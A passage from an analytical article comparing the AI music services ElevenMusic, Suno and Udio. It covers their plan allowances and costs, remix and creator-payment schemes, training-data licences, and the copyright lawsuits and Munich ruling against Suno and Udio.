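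| Suno Free | $0 | – | 50 credits a day (10 songs) | 2 | v6-mini only; audio uploads up to 8 minutes |
| Suno Pro | $10 | $8 | 2,500 credits a month (500 songs) | 2 | Audio uploads up to 30 minutes |
| Suno Premier | $30 | $24 | 10,000 credits a month (2,000 songs) | 2 | Audio uploads up to 30 minutes |
| Udio Free | $0 | – | 10 credits a day and 100 a month | 2 | Three 130-second songs a day |
| Udio Standard | $10 | $8 | 2,400 credits a month | 2 | No daily limit |
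| Udio Pro | $30 | $24 | 6,000 credits a month | 2 | No daily limit |

### Why the song counts are not like for like

Suno and ElevenMusic both allow five requests a day on their free plans. Suno makes two songs from each request, for a total of ten a day, while ElevenMusic gives free users one, for a total of five. Fixing a line of the lyrics or slowing the song down takes a new request, so Suno's free plan allows no more of these changes than ElevenMusic's, though it does give users a second version to choose from each time.

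How ElevenLabs counts generations matters more to subscribers than the whole April cut did. The May review describes the Pro allowance as 400 generations a month with up to four versions each. If each request counts once, however many versions it returns, a subscriber could get 1,600 versions a month at about 0.6 cents each. If every version counts separately, asking for four at a time would use up the allowance in 100 requests. ElevenLabs' help page lists the allowance as 400 "tracks", which fits the second reading better. Suno Pro covers 250 requests of two songs each, or 500 songs, so ElevenMusic Pro is either much more generous than Suno Pro or somewhat less generous.

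The help page doesn't mention Composer, so users can't tell from it whether a partial edit, such as remaking a song's second verse, uses up one of the day's five tracks.

Song length matters most in the comparison with Udio. In April, a free ElevenMusic song could run to five minutes, and it counted as one song whether it lasted five minutes or 15 seconds. A Udio credit covers 32 seconds. The two-and-a-half-minute folk-pop song would need at least five such clips in a row, and at least ten credits because Udio makes clips in pairs. At ten credits a song, the Standard plan would cover 240 songs a month at 4.2 cents each, well above the cost in ElevenMusic or in Suno's normal mode. Starting from a two-minute song would take fewer steps and could cost less, depending on how many credits the longer setting uses.

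Udio's allowance also looks smaller in minutes. Ten credits produce 5 minutes and 20 seconds of music, while five ElevenMusic songs at the five-minute maximum would last 25 minutes, although users may often want shorter songs.

Free and paying users don't always get the same model either. When Mulliner announced Music v2.5, he said ElevenMusic's plans differ in downloads and commercial use but mentioned no difference in the model, so free users seem to get the company's best one. A free song is therefore a fair sample of what a subscription would produce. Suno keeps its best models for subscribers, as it did in June. Someone trying Suno has to pay before hearing v6, and may not know whether a disappointing free song is due to the prompt or the smaller model.

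Suno's subscribers also wait less. In June, free users shared a queue, while Pro subscribers had priority and could have up to ten songs in progress at once.

### What a casual and a heavy user would pay

A casual user who makes two songs a month and tries ten versions of each could do so for free on all three services. Suno's free allowance covers ten versions in one day, and ElevenMusic's covers them in two. Udio allows three 130-second songs a day, so ten versions would take four days, and each would be 20 seconds shorter than the folk-pop song.

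Someone who makes two songs a month has little reason to subscribe for the allowance alone, since each song would cost about $5 on a $9.99 plan. They may still need to subscribe to keep their files, because a free Suno account allows only seven downloads in total and would run out in the fourth month. Udio users can't download songs at all.

A heavy user, such as a hobbyist who finishes 30 songs a month and tries 40 versions of each, would need 6,000 Suno credits for those 1,200 versions. Pro doesn't include that many, so this user would need Premier, which costs $30 a month, or $24 a month with yearly billing. If Max Mode doubles the credits needed per version, using it for everything would take 12,000 credits, more than Premier includes.

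If four versions count as one generation, ElevenMusic would be the cheapest choice by far, because the $9.99 plan would cover the 300 requests the hobbyist needs. If each version counts separately, the plan's 400 tracks would run out after ten days. Anyone planning to work at this pace can check which rule applies by making one request for four versions and seeing how much of the allowance is left.

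On Udio, 6,000 credits cover at most 600 two-and-a-half-minute songs built from short clips, half of what this hobbyist wants. But the user picks the better of two clips at every step, so they should be able to get a good song from fewer complete versions, and the $30 plan might be enough. A year of Suno Premier or Udio Pro costs $288, compared with $95.90 for ElevenMusic Pro.

The cut in April mainly hurts people between these extremes. Someone who makes 450 single versions a month would have fitted within ElevenMusic Pro at launch but now has to stop early or switch to Suno Pro. Such people are probably rare, since listening once to 400 songs of two and a half minutes takes almost 17 hours, and listening to the 2,000 in Suno's Premier plan takes 83. Few subscribers will make enough songs to reach the minimum costs of 2.0 and 2.5 cents a song. At 50 songs a month, ElevenMusic Pro and Suno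 Pro both cost about 20 cents a song, and their monthly bills differ by a penny.

Yearly billing saves a regular user 20% on any of these plans, but it means paying in advance for terms that may change. ElevenLabs reduced its free allowance within a month of launch. In August, Suno announced download limits that also applied to people who had already paid for a year without them. The only option Suno offered those subscribers in its *Upcoming Changes FAQ* was to cancel.

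## Listening, remixing and creator payments

An ElevenMusic Pro subscription also gives users a chance to earn money when other people play their songs. At launch, ElevenLabs promised artists "a direct path to monetization" and invited listeners to remix what they heard. It has published little about how the payments work, including whether artists earn anything when someone else's remix of their song becomes popular.

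### Finding something to play

ElevenMusic launched with charts, new releases and mood stations. It also has a discovery feed called Explore, where newly published songs appear. According to Wieduwilt, people can browse it and listen without an account. The AI Musicpreneur's May review puts the feed at more than 4,000 tracks, but it may have misread ElevenLabs' claim that 4,000 artists were using the service. The software directory AlternativeTo also lists albums and live sessions on ElevenMusic.

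When users first publish a song, they fill in a name, a short biography and a picture for their artist page. Their later songs appear on the same page, where other users can follow them.

ElevenMusic gives each user a personal playlist of 33 tracks that changes every Sunday. According to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Mixes on ElevenMusic*, the app chooses the tracks based on what the user plays, saves, skips, likes and generates. New users get trending tracks until the app has enough information about their taste, which can take as few as three favourited songs.

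Of the 33 tracks in each playlist, the model generates 11 for a Pro subscriber and five for a free user, and nobody else hears those songs. The rest are other users' songs from the library, 22 for a subscriber and 28 for a free user. ElevenLabs says its longer-term goal is to "generate around you" rather than recommend music. That may well suit listeners, but it fits awkwardly with the service's promise to help independent artists find an audience. The company doesn't explain whether plays of the private songs affect what artists earn.

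### Making and publishing a remix

Suppose the folk-pop song about the friend's move is now public, and a stranger wants to turn it into a dance track. As The AI Musicpreneur described on the day of the April launch, the stranger finds the song in Explore, hovers over it, clicks Remix and asks for a different genre, tempo or mood. They do this with a written prompt, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*. The prompt might be "house, 128 BPM, euphoric, piano chords".

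The model then makes a new recording, whereas a DJ would speed up the existing one. ElevenLabs doesn't specify how much of the original melody or singing the model keeps. A new tempo also changes the length. If the model kept all 60 bars of the folk-pop song, the version at 128 beats per minute would last about 1 minute 53 seconds instead of two and a half minutes.

A published remix appears on the remixer's own artist page and in Explore, like any other song. Since September, ElevenLabs has blocked downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs, as Mulliner announced, so remixes will probably reach listeners only inside ElevenMusic.

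How a remix credits the original artist is less clear. ElevenLabs told Music Business Worldwide that its music model "prioritizes artist rights, attribution, and community". But neither the launch announcement nor Wieduwilt's guide describes a credit line, a link from a remix to its source, or a way for artists to refuse remixes. The May review found a Remix button on every track in Explore.

Suno's *Remix FAQ's* uses "remix" for four tools, called Cover, Extend, Reuse and Speed. Each remix links to the original song, and listeners can trace a cover of a cover back to the first version. The original song's page also lists its remixes. Creators can allow or forbid remixing for each song and change that choice at any time. For an artist who mainly wants recognition, this is a better arrangement than anything ElevenLabs has described.

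Udio's remix tool has a slider that sets how much the new version differs from the original. Low settings generally keep the melody, while higher settings can change the melody or the singer. This makes the tool useful for trying variations on one's own song, whereas ElevenLabs presents remixing mainly as a way to rework other people's songs.

### What ElevenMusic pays its creators

To earn money on ElevenMusic, a creator needs a Pro subscription, 11,000 lifetime streams on the platform and 50 followers, according to the May review. ElevenLabs pays eligible creators based on their share of all streams on the service.

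The newsletter business behind the review has disclosed that ElevenLabs is a partner, but the conditions are probably accurate. Wieduwilt's guide includes a screenshot of the app's instructions to subscribe to Pro, reach 11,000 streams and build a following. The figure of 50 followers comes only from the newsletter and its author.

It is uncertain whether the conditions still apply in December. ElevenLabs refers creators to the Creator Royalty Terms for details, but the latest published account of the thresholds is from May, and the company had already changed its song limits once by then. In late November, White listed publishing, sharing and downloading among the things users can do with a finished track but didn't mention earning, which was one of the main attractions in April. The article is a guide to choosing between two products, so the omission doesn't show that the payments have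 ended.

The 11,000 streams are much harder to reach than the 50 followers. If all 50 followers played one of the creator's songs every day, reaching 11,000 streams would take 220 days. Wieduwilt advises creators to build an audience on the free plan first and subscribe when streams start arriving. Someone who wants Pro only for the payments could save money by waiting until they have nearly qualified.

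Spotify also has a minimum, but it applies to each track separately. A track must reach 1,000 streams in a year before it earns royalties, according to CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023). ElevenMusic apparently counts all of a creator's songs together and never resets the count. Someone with 100 songs could qualify there with 110 plays of each, while none of those songs would earn anything on Spotify. A musician with one song that gets 2,000 plays a year would be paid on Spotify every year but would need five and a half years to qualify on ElevenMusic.

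The AI Musicpreneur says the threshold exists to keep out spam. It should discourage people who upload a few songs hoping for quick money. It is less likely to stop people who upload hundreds, because their combined streams can reach 11,000 even if few people like any one song. The subscription requirement may deter them more, since each extra account costs $9.99 a month.

Nobody outside ElevenLabs can calculate what a qualifying creator would earn. The launch announcement said only that earnings depend on "listener engagement, eligibility thresholds, and platform revenue", and PYMNTS reported in May that the company had not disclosed the payout structure. The AI Musicpreneur sometimes calls these "per-stream" payments, which may lead readers to expect a fixed rate. If ElevenLabs instead divides a pool of money by each creator's share of streams, the rate would vary. More listening by free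 users, for example, would add streams without adding subscription income, so each stream would earn less.

A creator has to earn at least $9.99 a month to cover the subscription. At a hypothetical rate of 0.3 cents a stream, that would take 3,330 streams a month, so a creator with 11,000 streams a year would lose money by subscribing only for the payments.

In May, the AI Musicpreneur wrote that Suno had no way of paying creators for plays, and that the chance to earn was also ElevenMusic's advantage over Udio. However, few ElevenMusic users were likely to qualify for payment.

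### Selling licences on the Music Marketplace

ElevenLabs also pays people for AI songs through the Music Marketplace, which opened inside ElevenCreative on 19 March, according to The AI Musicpreneur (2026). Creators earn money from each licence they sell, for example to someone who needs background music for a video, regardless of how many plays a song gets.

ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace* describes three licences that a buyer can choose from. The narrowest, for social media, covers the buyer's own videos, podcasts and websites. The paid marketing licence adds advertisements and work for clients, and the offline licence adds live events, shops and other physical spaces. Films, television, radio and large games require a separate agreement. No licence lets the buyer release the song on a streaming service.

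Creators initially receive 25% of a licence's purchase price, before any fees and taxes, and ElevenLabs keeps the rest. ElevenLabs' *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?* says the creator's share will increase over time for active users, but not by how much. Creators can publish up to five tracks a day.

Creators have little control over the rest of the deal. Under ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026), the company sets the price of each song and can change how it calculates the creator's reward. Creators give up any claim to other royalties for the uses the addendum covers. They can withdraw a song from sale, but people who have already bought a licence can keep using it.

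According to ElevenLabs' documentation, a creator earns when someone buys their song, and the buyer can then remix it as often as they like while their ElevenLabs subscription lasts. A buyer who made 50 versions for a client would therefore pay the original creator once. Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* reported that creators earn each time a paid subscriber remixes or licenses a track, which could suggest a payment for every remix.

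Even so, the Marketplace is clearer than ElevenMusic about who gets paid. The money comes from an identifiable buyer, the creator knows the starting percentage, and the person whose song is remixed receives a share.

### The $11 million paid for voices

When promoting both services, ElevenLabs said it had already paid creators more than $11 million. All of that money went to people who had shared their voices, not to musicians. In ElevenLabs' voice library, a person can offer an AI copy of their voice and earn money whenever a paying customer uses it, for example to narrate an audiobook or a training video.

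The $11 million in voice payments shows that ElevenLabs can run a payment system and pays out substantial sums. Its co-founder Mati Staniszewski went further in March, saying the earning potential for musicians was "just as significant". The voice payments are weak evidence for that. ElevenLabs didn't say how many people shared the money or what a typical person earned, so it isn't clear that many people earn a good income even from voices.

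Songs are also harder to sell than voices. A company that chooses a voice for its videos has a reason to keep it, because customers come to recognise it. A listener can play a song a few times and move on, and someone who needs background music can generate their own for a few cents. Users had made 14 million songs by March, so even if musicians had received the whole $11 million, they would have earned an average of about 79 cents per song. Most of those songs were probably never meant for sale, but the comparison gives some idea of the competition a seller may face.

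Voice creators also have different terms. They don't need a paid subscription, and ElevenLabs usually pays them every six to eight days once they have earned $10. Their default rate depends on how much notice they agree to give before withdrawing a voice.

| | ElevenMusic | Music Marketplace | Voice library |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns money | Plays of published songs | Sales of licences | Use of a voice by paying customers |
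| Creator's rate | Depends on share of streams; amount undisclosed | Starts at 25% of the price | Depends partly on the notice period |
| Conditions for payment | Pro, 11,000 streams and 50 followers, as of May | Stripe payment account | Stripe payment account and usually $10 in earnings |
| Total announced | None | None | More than $11 million by March 2026 |

### Do artists earn anything from remixes of their songs?

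ElevenLabs and its partners presented remixing as good for artists' incomes. Roahn Hylton, who produced the album released with the service, told Music Business Worldwide that ElevenMusic would keep ownership with artists and writers "while creating new ways to monetize". Hylton was promoting the album and gave no example of an artist who had earned money from a remix.

In its launch announcement, ElevenLabs says that users can publish "original tracks or remixes" and earn from them, but it doesn't promise the original artist a share. The maker of a popular remix can be paid if they meet the conditions. ElevenLabs has agreements to pay the owners of music used to train its model, but those payments are separate from any reward for having a song remixed on the app.

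If the original artist gets no share, a remix could reduce their income. Suppose ElevenLabs had $1,000 to divide in a month with 100,000 streams, and everyone qualified for payment. An artist with 2,000 of those streams would get $20. If 1,000 of them moved to someone else's remix, the artist and the remixer would get $10 each, leaving the artist with one cent after paying for Pro. If the remix instead attracted 1,000 extra streams and the pool stayed at $1,000, the artist would get $19.80.

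The artist would gain if the remix led people back to the original. With 500 more streams of the original on top of the remix's 1,000, the artist's payment would rise to about $24.60. Remixes have often helped musicians this way, but listeners need to be able to see where a remix came from, so the missing details about credit matter for income as well. Remixes could also help everyone if they persuaded more people to subscribe. ElevenLabs has released no figures on whether either is happening.

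Other companies have made more definite promises to the original artists. Deezer's Remix Lab, which uses conventional editing tools instead of AI, requires the artist's consent and pays royalties on every stream of a remix, according to Constantin's *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (2026). Spotify plans a similar arrangement for AI remixes. Artists distributed by Believe or TuneCore can opt in and will earn royalties from fans' remixes and covers, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026).

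ElevenLabs has accepted the same principle in its agreement with Universal. The remix service they are developing will use songs only from artists who opt in, and Universal told ArtistDirect that those artists would be paid fairly. The companies have not announced how they will calculate payments. ElevenLabs has not clearly promised independent musicians on ElevenMusic either a choice or payment.

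YouTube has become stricter about AI songs that compete with human musicians for the same money. In December it stopped paying fully AI-made songs from YouTube Music and Premium subscriptions, though they can still earn advertising revenue (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). ElevenMusic could not easily copy that rule, because ElevenLabs says every track on the service is made with its model. A songwriter who spends weeks on a song on ElevenMusic competes for the same payments as someone who remixes it in a minute.

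## Where the training music comes from

ElevenLabs has also agreed to pay musicians whose existing songs it uses to train Eleven Music, whether or not they publish anything in the app. It signed its first licences with the music industry while the major labels were suing Suno and Udio for training without permission. Both have since signed licences too. ElevenLabs calls its model "fully licensed", but it has published too little about the training data for outsiders to confirm that.

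### Why a song needs two licences

A developer trains a music generator by copying a very large number of recordings and having the model learn patterns from them. Copyright owners normally decide who may copy their work, so the developer needs their permission unless the law makes an exception.

Every recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody, harmony and lyrics, and usually belongs to the songwriters or their publisher. The other covers the recording, which is one particular performance of the composition, and usually belongs to the performer or a record label. A composition can have many recordings with different owners, and training on any of them also copies the composition.

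Suppose two people write a song and one of them records it for an independent label. The label can license the recording, and each writer's publisher can license that writer's share of the composition. If the writers have different publishers, a cautious developer would want agreement from both publishers as well as the label. One refusal can keep the song out of the training data.

Different organisations enforce the copyrights in recordings and compositions. In the United States, record labels are suing Suno and Udio over recordings. In Germany, a society that represents songwriters and publishers has won a case against Suno over compositions. An AI company that settles with a label may therefore still have to deal with the songwriters.

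The sums at stake in copyright cases are large enough to threaten a company. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Anthropic, an AI company, ended its dispute with book authors in July 2026 with a settlement of about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, according to *KI-Flash* (2026) from the German law firm SKW Schwarz. That comes to about $1.45 billion. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without permission, but many of Anthropic's copies came from pirate libraries.

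Licences also help a company sell its product. PYMNTS reports that ElevenLabs is using its position on licensing to win business customers and artist partnerships. A company that puts AI music in an advertisement has more to lose from a copyright dispute than someone making a birthday song.

### ElevenLabs' deals with Merlin, Kobalt and Believe

Before releasing Eleven Music, ElevenLabs signed deals with SourceAudio, which licenses music for uses such as film and television, and Landr, a music production and distribution platform, according to Billboard. In August 2025, it announced the model along with agreements with Merlin and Kobalt, which were to give it access to much better-known music.

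Merlin said in the Business Wire release about the deals that its members hold 15% of the recorded music market. ElevenLabs can probably use far less than that, because Merlin's members and Kobalt's songwriters have to opt in. At the start, a song was also eligible only if Merlin members and Kobalt controlled all the rights in both the recording and the composition, which would have excluded the folk-pop song with two publishers.

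Billboard obtained an email in which Kobalt explained the terms to its songwriters. The licence applies worldwide and lasts two years, so it should end around August 2027 if it began when the companies announced it. Songwriters who opt in share a royalty pool based on how many of their works ElevenLabs used in training. A source told Billboard that a song's popularity on other digital platforms also affects the payment, but declined to say how Kobalt measures it.

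In a hypothetical pool of $100,000 for 10,000 works, a songwriter with 20 works would get $200 if every work counted equally, or about $399 if those 20 were popular enough to count double and all the others counted once. Billboard didn't report the pool's real size or whether it grows with ElevenLabs' music revenue, so songwriters can't tell from the formula whether opting in is worthwhile.

Under this formula, payments don't depend on how often users generate something that resembles a particular song. ElevenLabs therefore doesn't have to work out which training songs influenced each result, which is technically difficult. But a songwriter earns nothing extra even if the model constantly imitates their style.

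Kobalt negotiated a "most favored nations" clause, which entitles it to terms as good as those of any other publisher or label. This was a notable concession because publishers and songwriters have often received less than labels and performers. The clause could become more valuable now that Universal has signed with ElevenLabs, although it may not apply to a separate remix service.

The email also listed limits on the model's output. Songs should contain no "identifiable soundalikes", and ElevenLabs should monitor how people use the songs through watermarks and audio fingerprints, which help identify a recording. Less is known about Merlin's contract, but a source told Billboard that its safeguards and payments were similar.

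Believe, the distribution company that owns TuneCore, confirmed a licence with ElevenLabs on 30 April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. It announced the same day that it would block AI tracks from unlicensed platforms. The report did not include the licence's duration, royalty rate or number of songs, so this deal is harder to assess than Kobalt's.

### How Suno and Udio ended up in court

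Suno and Udio trained their models without first getting permission. The major labels sued them in June 2024, about two months after Udio's service opened. The labels asked the courts to forbid further training on their recordings and to award $150,000 for each one infringed, according to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. Suno's chief executive replied that the technology was "transformative" and designed to make new songs rather than repeat old ones.

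Suno admitted that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" the labels' own, and Udio made a similar admission. Both have also acknowledged taking audio from YouTube, which the labels call "stream ripping", meaning saving a stream as a permanent file. Suno repeated the YouTube admission in September 2026 in its answer to an amended complaint, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

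Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in late 2025 and with Suno that November. By July 2026 Udio also had licences from Merlin, Kobalt, Believe and the National Music Publishers' Association, according to the complaint reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Sony has settled with neither company, and Universal is still suing Suno.

*Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Suno retired its older models because it had agreed to in its settlement with Warner. Users who preferred the sound of an older model lost access to it because of how Suno had trained it.

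### The remaining lawsuits

The table lists the main cases that were still open in the latest reports, which date from July to October 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) summarizes the suits against Suno.

| Who is suing | Defendant and court | Subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, since June 2024 | Suno, Massachusetts | 560 recordings; YouTube downloads | Motions for a ruling due by 22 June 2027 |
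| Universal and Sony, since September 2026 | Suno, Massachusetts | 60,202 more recordings | Suno has asked for a pause |
| Sony, since June 2024 | Udio, New York | 333 recordings | No ruling on fair use |
| Sony, since July 2026 | Udio, New York | 30,117 more recordings | Newly filed |
| GEMA (German songwriters and publishers) | Suno, Munich | Six compositions | GEMA largely won; not final |
| Koda (Danish music creators) | Suno, Copenhagen | Copyright | Filed November 2025 |
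| SOCAN (Canadian music creators) | Suno, Federal Court of Canada | Copyright | Filed September 2026 |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | Suno and the data company Bright Data | Copyright; possibly over $1 billion in damages | Filed August 2026 |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists | Suno, Massachusetts | Use of names and likenesses | Proposed class action, September 2026 |

American judges have ruled on which recordings and claims belong in the labels' cases, but not yet on whether the training was legal. On 29 June, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its original case against Udio, partly because they would require much more evidence. On 18 August, Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to add 61,026 recordings to the Suno case and suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one a month later, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second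 suit against Suno* (2026).

The labels had found these recordings by comparing the companies' training data with their own catalogues. They say these are only a small fraction of the matches. At $150,000 each, the 560 recordings in the original Suno case could cost the company $84 million. The 60,202 in the new case could cost just over $9 billion, far more than Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. A court could award much less, but even a small part of that sum would hurt a company of Suno's size.

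Judge Saylor allowed the labels to add their claim about YouTube downloads, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026). The labels accuse Suno of getting around the "rolling cipher", a technical measure meant to stop people from saving YouTube's streams. Suno disputes that the relevant law covers the measure and that the labels can sue over it. A win for the labels on this claim could also weaken Suno's fair use defence, because earlier rulings on AI training treated pirated sources less favourably.

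In its filing of 20 October, Suno argues that any copying happened in a back-end process that the public never sees and served to make a new product. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) lists several other defences, including that the labels are misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly. To support its fair use argument, Suno has pointed to two earlier cases about books, in which judges ruled for Anthropic and Meta.

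The disagreement about fair use is largely about what counts as harm. The labels argue that large numbers of AI songs reduce the value of human music even if none copies a particular recording, which lawyers call market dilution. This argument is stronger for music than for books in one respect, because a generated song can immediately replace a human song in a playlist. In their new complaint, the labels cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that more than half of its daily uploads in July were AI tracks. But uploads are weak evidence of lost income, because a track that nobody plays doesn't reduce anyone else's earnings.

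A decision is still far off. Judge Saylor has extended the timetable, and the parties now have until 22 June 2027 to ask for a decision without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) had predicted an important ruling that summer. Suno wants the newer case to wait for the result of this one.

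### The Munich ruling of 31 July

The Munich Regional Court has gone much further than the American courts. On 31 July it ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which had sued Suno over six compositions, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". When GEMA prompted Suno with the title, the original lyrics and a musical style, it generated songs whose melody, harmony and rhythm closely resembled the originals.

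The court concluded that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had "memorised" the songs, meaning that the models contained them in a form users could extract. Suno argued that its models hold only general statistical patterns and that GEMA had steered them with elaborate prompts. The judges found the prompts simple and held Suno, not its users, responsible for the results, as Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains.

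GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts for each song, according to SKW Schwarz. The experiment is still good evidence of memorisation, because a model that had learned only general patterns should not produce a close copy of a specific song at all. But an ordinary user would be unlikely to recreate "Daddy Cool" by accident if it took that many attempts. GEMA also lost one of its claims because of the number of attempts, as the court was not satisfied that people could get the songs whenever they wanted, which that claim required.

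The judges also applied American law to the training in the United States and decided that it was not fair use. All four of the factors in the American test counted against Suno:

| Factor | The Munich court's view |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Suno produced close copies, not new works, and bypassed YouTube's protection |
| Nature of the originals | Suno used their creative parts, not just facts or ideas |
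| Amount used | The copied music reached the public through the generated songs |
| Effect on the market | The generated songs could replace the originals |

GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* overstates the Munich decision by presenting it as confirmation that American law requires a licence. American judges don't have to follow a German court's reading of their law, and the decision depended heavily on songs that closely resembled the originals. The American labels also want to win on the basis of songs that merely compete with theirs, which is a harder case to make.

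*Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that Suno said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal. The court also ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training, even in the United States, but it is unclear how GEMA would enforce that part. The court has not yet set damages. Suno has since retired the two models in the case, so how much the ruling matters to current users depends on what v6 was trained on.

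### What Suno used to train v6

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that the company trained v6 from scratch on different data than it used for its older models. This data consists of music from its partners and data about users, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Warner chose which of its music to hand over. Since the launch on 9 September, Suno has shared part of its revenue with the partners, who decide how to pass the money on.

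Suno named Warner, BMG and Believe as partners in the launch of v6, but the licensed music in the first version probably came mainly from Warner. When v6 launched, BMG's music had only "begun being added", and Believe had announced the day before that music from participating artists and labels would be included. Constantin points out that Suno didn't disclose which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

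It is also unclear what the user data includes. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it learns from which of the two versions made for each request the user prefers, and that it did not use audio users had uploaded. But Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a statement about training data that California law requires, lists user content among the sources for its models. Suno's terms of service define content to include both what users submit and the songs they generate.

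In the same disclosure, Suno says that it has more than 100 million audio files of training data and that it uses synthetic (computer-generated) data. By comparison, GEMA's new licensed collection for AI developers has about 178,000 sound files. Songs made by Suno's own users could account for much of the difference. If the company trained v6 on songs from its older models, the unlicensed recordings used to train those models would have influenced v6 indirectly.

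Universal and Sony may suspect this. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). The disclosure can't settle the question because it describes Suno's models in general and has no section on v6. It also doesn't mention YouTube, although Suno admits taking training audio from there. Suno's statement that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony may be literally true even if the labels are right about the indirect influence.

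Brody played down the importance of training data and credited much of the improvement in v6 to research and better tuning. Suno had a reason to say so, since it had just given up two of the three major catalogues. But if Brody is right, ElevenLabs should be able to make a good model with a fairly small licensed catalogue.

### The agreement between Universal and ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs announced its agreement with Universal on 10 September, the day after v6 came out. The agreement combines a multi-year licence with a plan to develop products together. The first product is the planned remix platform for fans, which will also offer mashups and what ElevenLabs calls "personalized vocal experiences".

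The agreement does not bring Universal's artists to ElevenMusic, because the platform will be separate from the app. A user who wants to turn a Universal artist's song into a house track will have to wait for the new service, and can do it there only if the artist takes part.

ElevenLabs also hasn't claimed that it trained Music v2.5 on Universal's recordings. It released the model one day after announcing the agreement, so it probably didn't train the model on them. The companies could use the catalogue in later models, but they didn't promise to in the announcement.

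*UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes agreements like this as a way to turn AI companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers. That fits Udio better than ElevenLabs, which the labels did not sue in 2024. For ElevenLabs, the agreement is mainly a sign of trust from Universal, which is still suing Suno. But Universal also signed with Udio after accusing it of mass infringement, so its willingness to work with an AI company is weak evidence of how that company trained its earlier models.

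### What "fully licensed" leaves out

When ElevenLabs launched the wider service in April, it called ElevenMusic "fully licensed" and "artist-first by design", according to Billboard. Its music strategy lead, Derek Cournoyer, also spoke of a "fully licensed music model". The company said in PYMNTS that it had trained the model on cleared content from the start.

In its simplest sense, "fully licensed" means that ElevenLabs had permission for every recording and composition in the training data. The licences it has announced, such as those with Merlin and Kobalt, don't prove this, because it could also have trained on other music without permission. Ruling that out would require a complete list of the training data and the permission for each item, and ElevenLabs has published neither.

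In its August 2025 press release, ElevenLabs said that Merlin's and Kobalt's artists would take part in a later model, Eleven Music Pro. The app still ran on the first Eleven Music model in April 2026, when the company called the service fully licensed. Unless ElevenLabs had retrained that model in the meantime, it was not trained on music from Merlin or Kobalt, the company's two best-known licensors. The training music may have come from SourceAudio, Landr and other partners that the company hasn't named. In that case "fully licensed" could still be true, but the licences would cover much less famous catalogues than the publicity suggested.

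Music v2, released in May, may be the promised model under a different name. ElevenLabs could clear this up by listing the catalogues used to train each version. Kobalt's songs can't easily be removed from a model trained on them, and it is unclear from Billboard's report whether ElevenLabs may keep using such a model after the two-year licence ends.

California's law on training data should make it easier to check what AI music companies train on. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish the sources of their training data and disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material, according to Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2026). Developers must update this information when they substantially change a system. Suno has a page for this purpose, but it is vague. ElevenLabs does not seem to have an easy-to-find equivalent for Eleven Music.

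Outsiders know more about the data behind Suno's old models than about the data behind Eleven Music. The labels' lawsuit forced Suno to open its training data to their experts, who matched tens of thousands of recordings. No court has made ElevenLabs do the same. The major labels haven't sued ElevenLabs, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than an inspection would be.

#### Whose permission counts

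Licensing every recording would still leave some musicians unhappy. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner over its deal with Suno and Universal over its deal with Udio. Bristows reports that the union says the labels neither paid nor informed the musicians who performed on the licensed recordings. A session drummer usually doesn't own any part of the recording, so the label can license it without the drummer's agreement.

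The union's suit doesn't concern ElevenLabs, but the same problem could arise there. Kobalt's songwriters can choose whether to take part. At Merlin, labels and distributors make that choice, and ElevenLabs hasn't explained whether every performer on a recording has a say. "Fully licensed" can mean that all the copyright owners agreed, even if some performers never heard about the agreement.

Songwriters who did agree may also have expected a different product. In its 2025 email, Kobalt described a library of custom background music for studios, brands and creators, along with novelty songs and safe music for social media. Kobalt said the model was not meant to replace traditional uses of the writers' songs. Eight months later, ElevenLabs launched a consumer service where people listen to AI songs on charts and mood stations. Billboard called this a significant shift but could not establish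 whether it affected the royalties.

A song on a mood station competes with human music more directly than background music in a company video does. The contract may well allow both uses, but a songwriter who agreed to background music could reasonably object to mood stations. ElevenLabs' claim to be "artist-first" would be more convincing if it had asked songwriters for permission again.

### How much of the early advantage remains

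In August 2025 ElevenLabs could offer licensed music while both rivals were fighting all three major labels. This is how the known agreements looked by September 2026:

| Rights owner | ElevenLabs | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | September 2026, for a separate platform first | Suing | October 2025 |
| Sony | None known | Suing | Suing |
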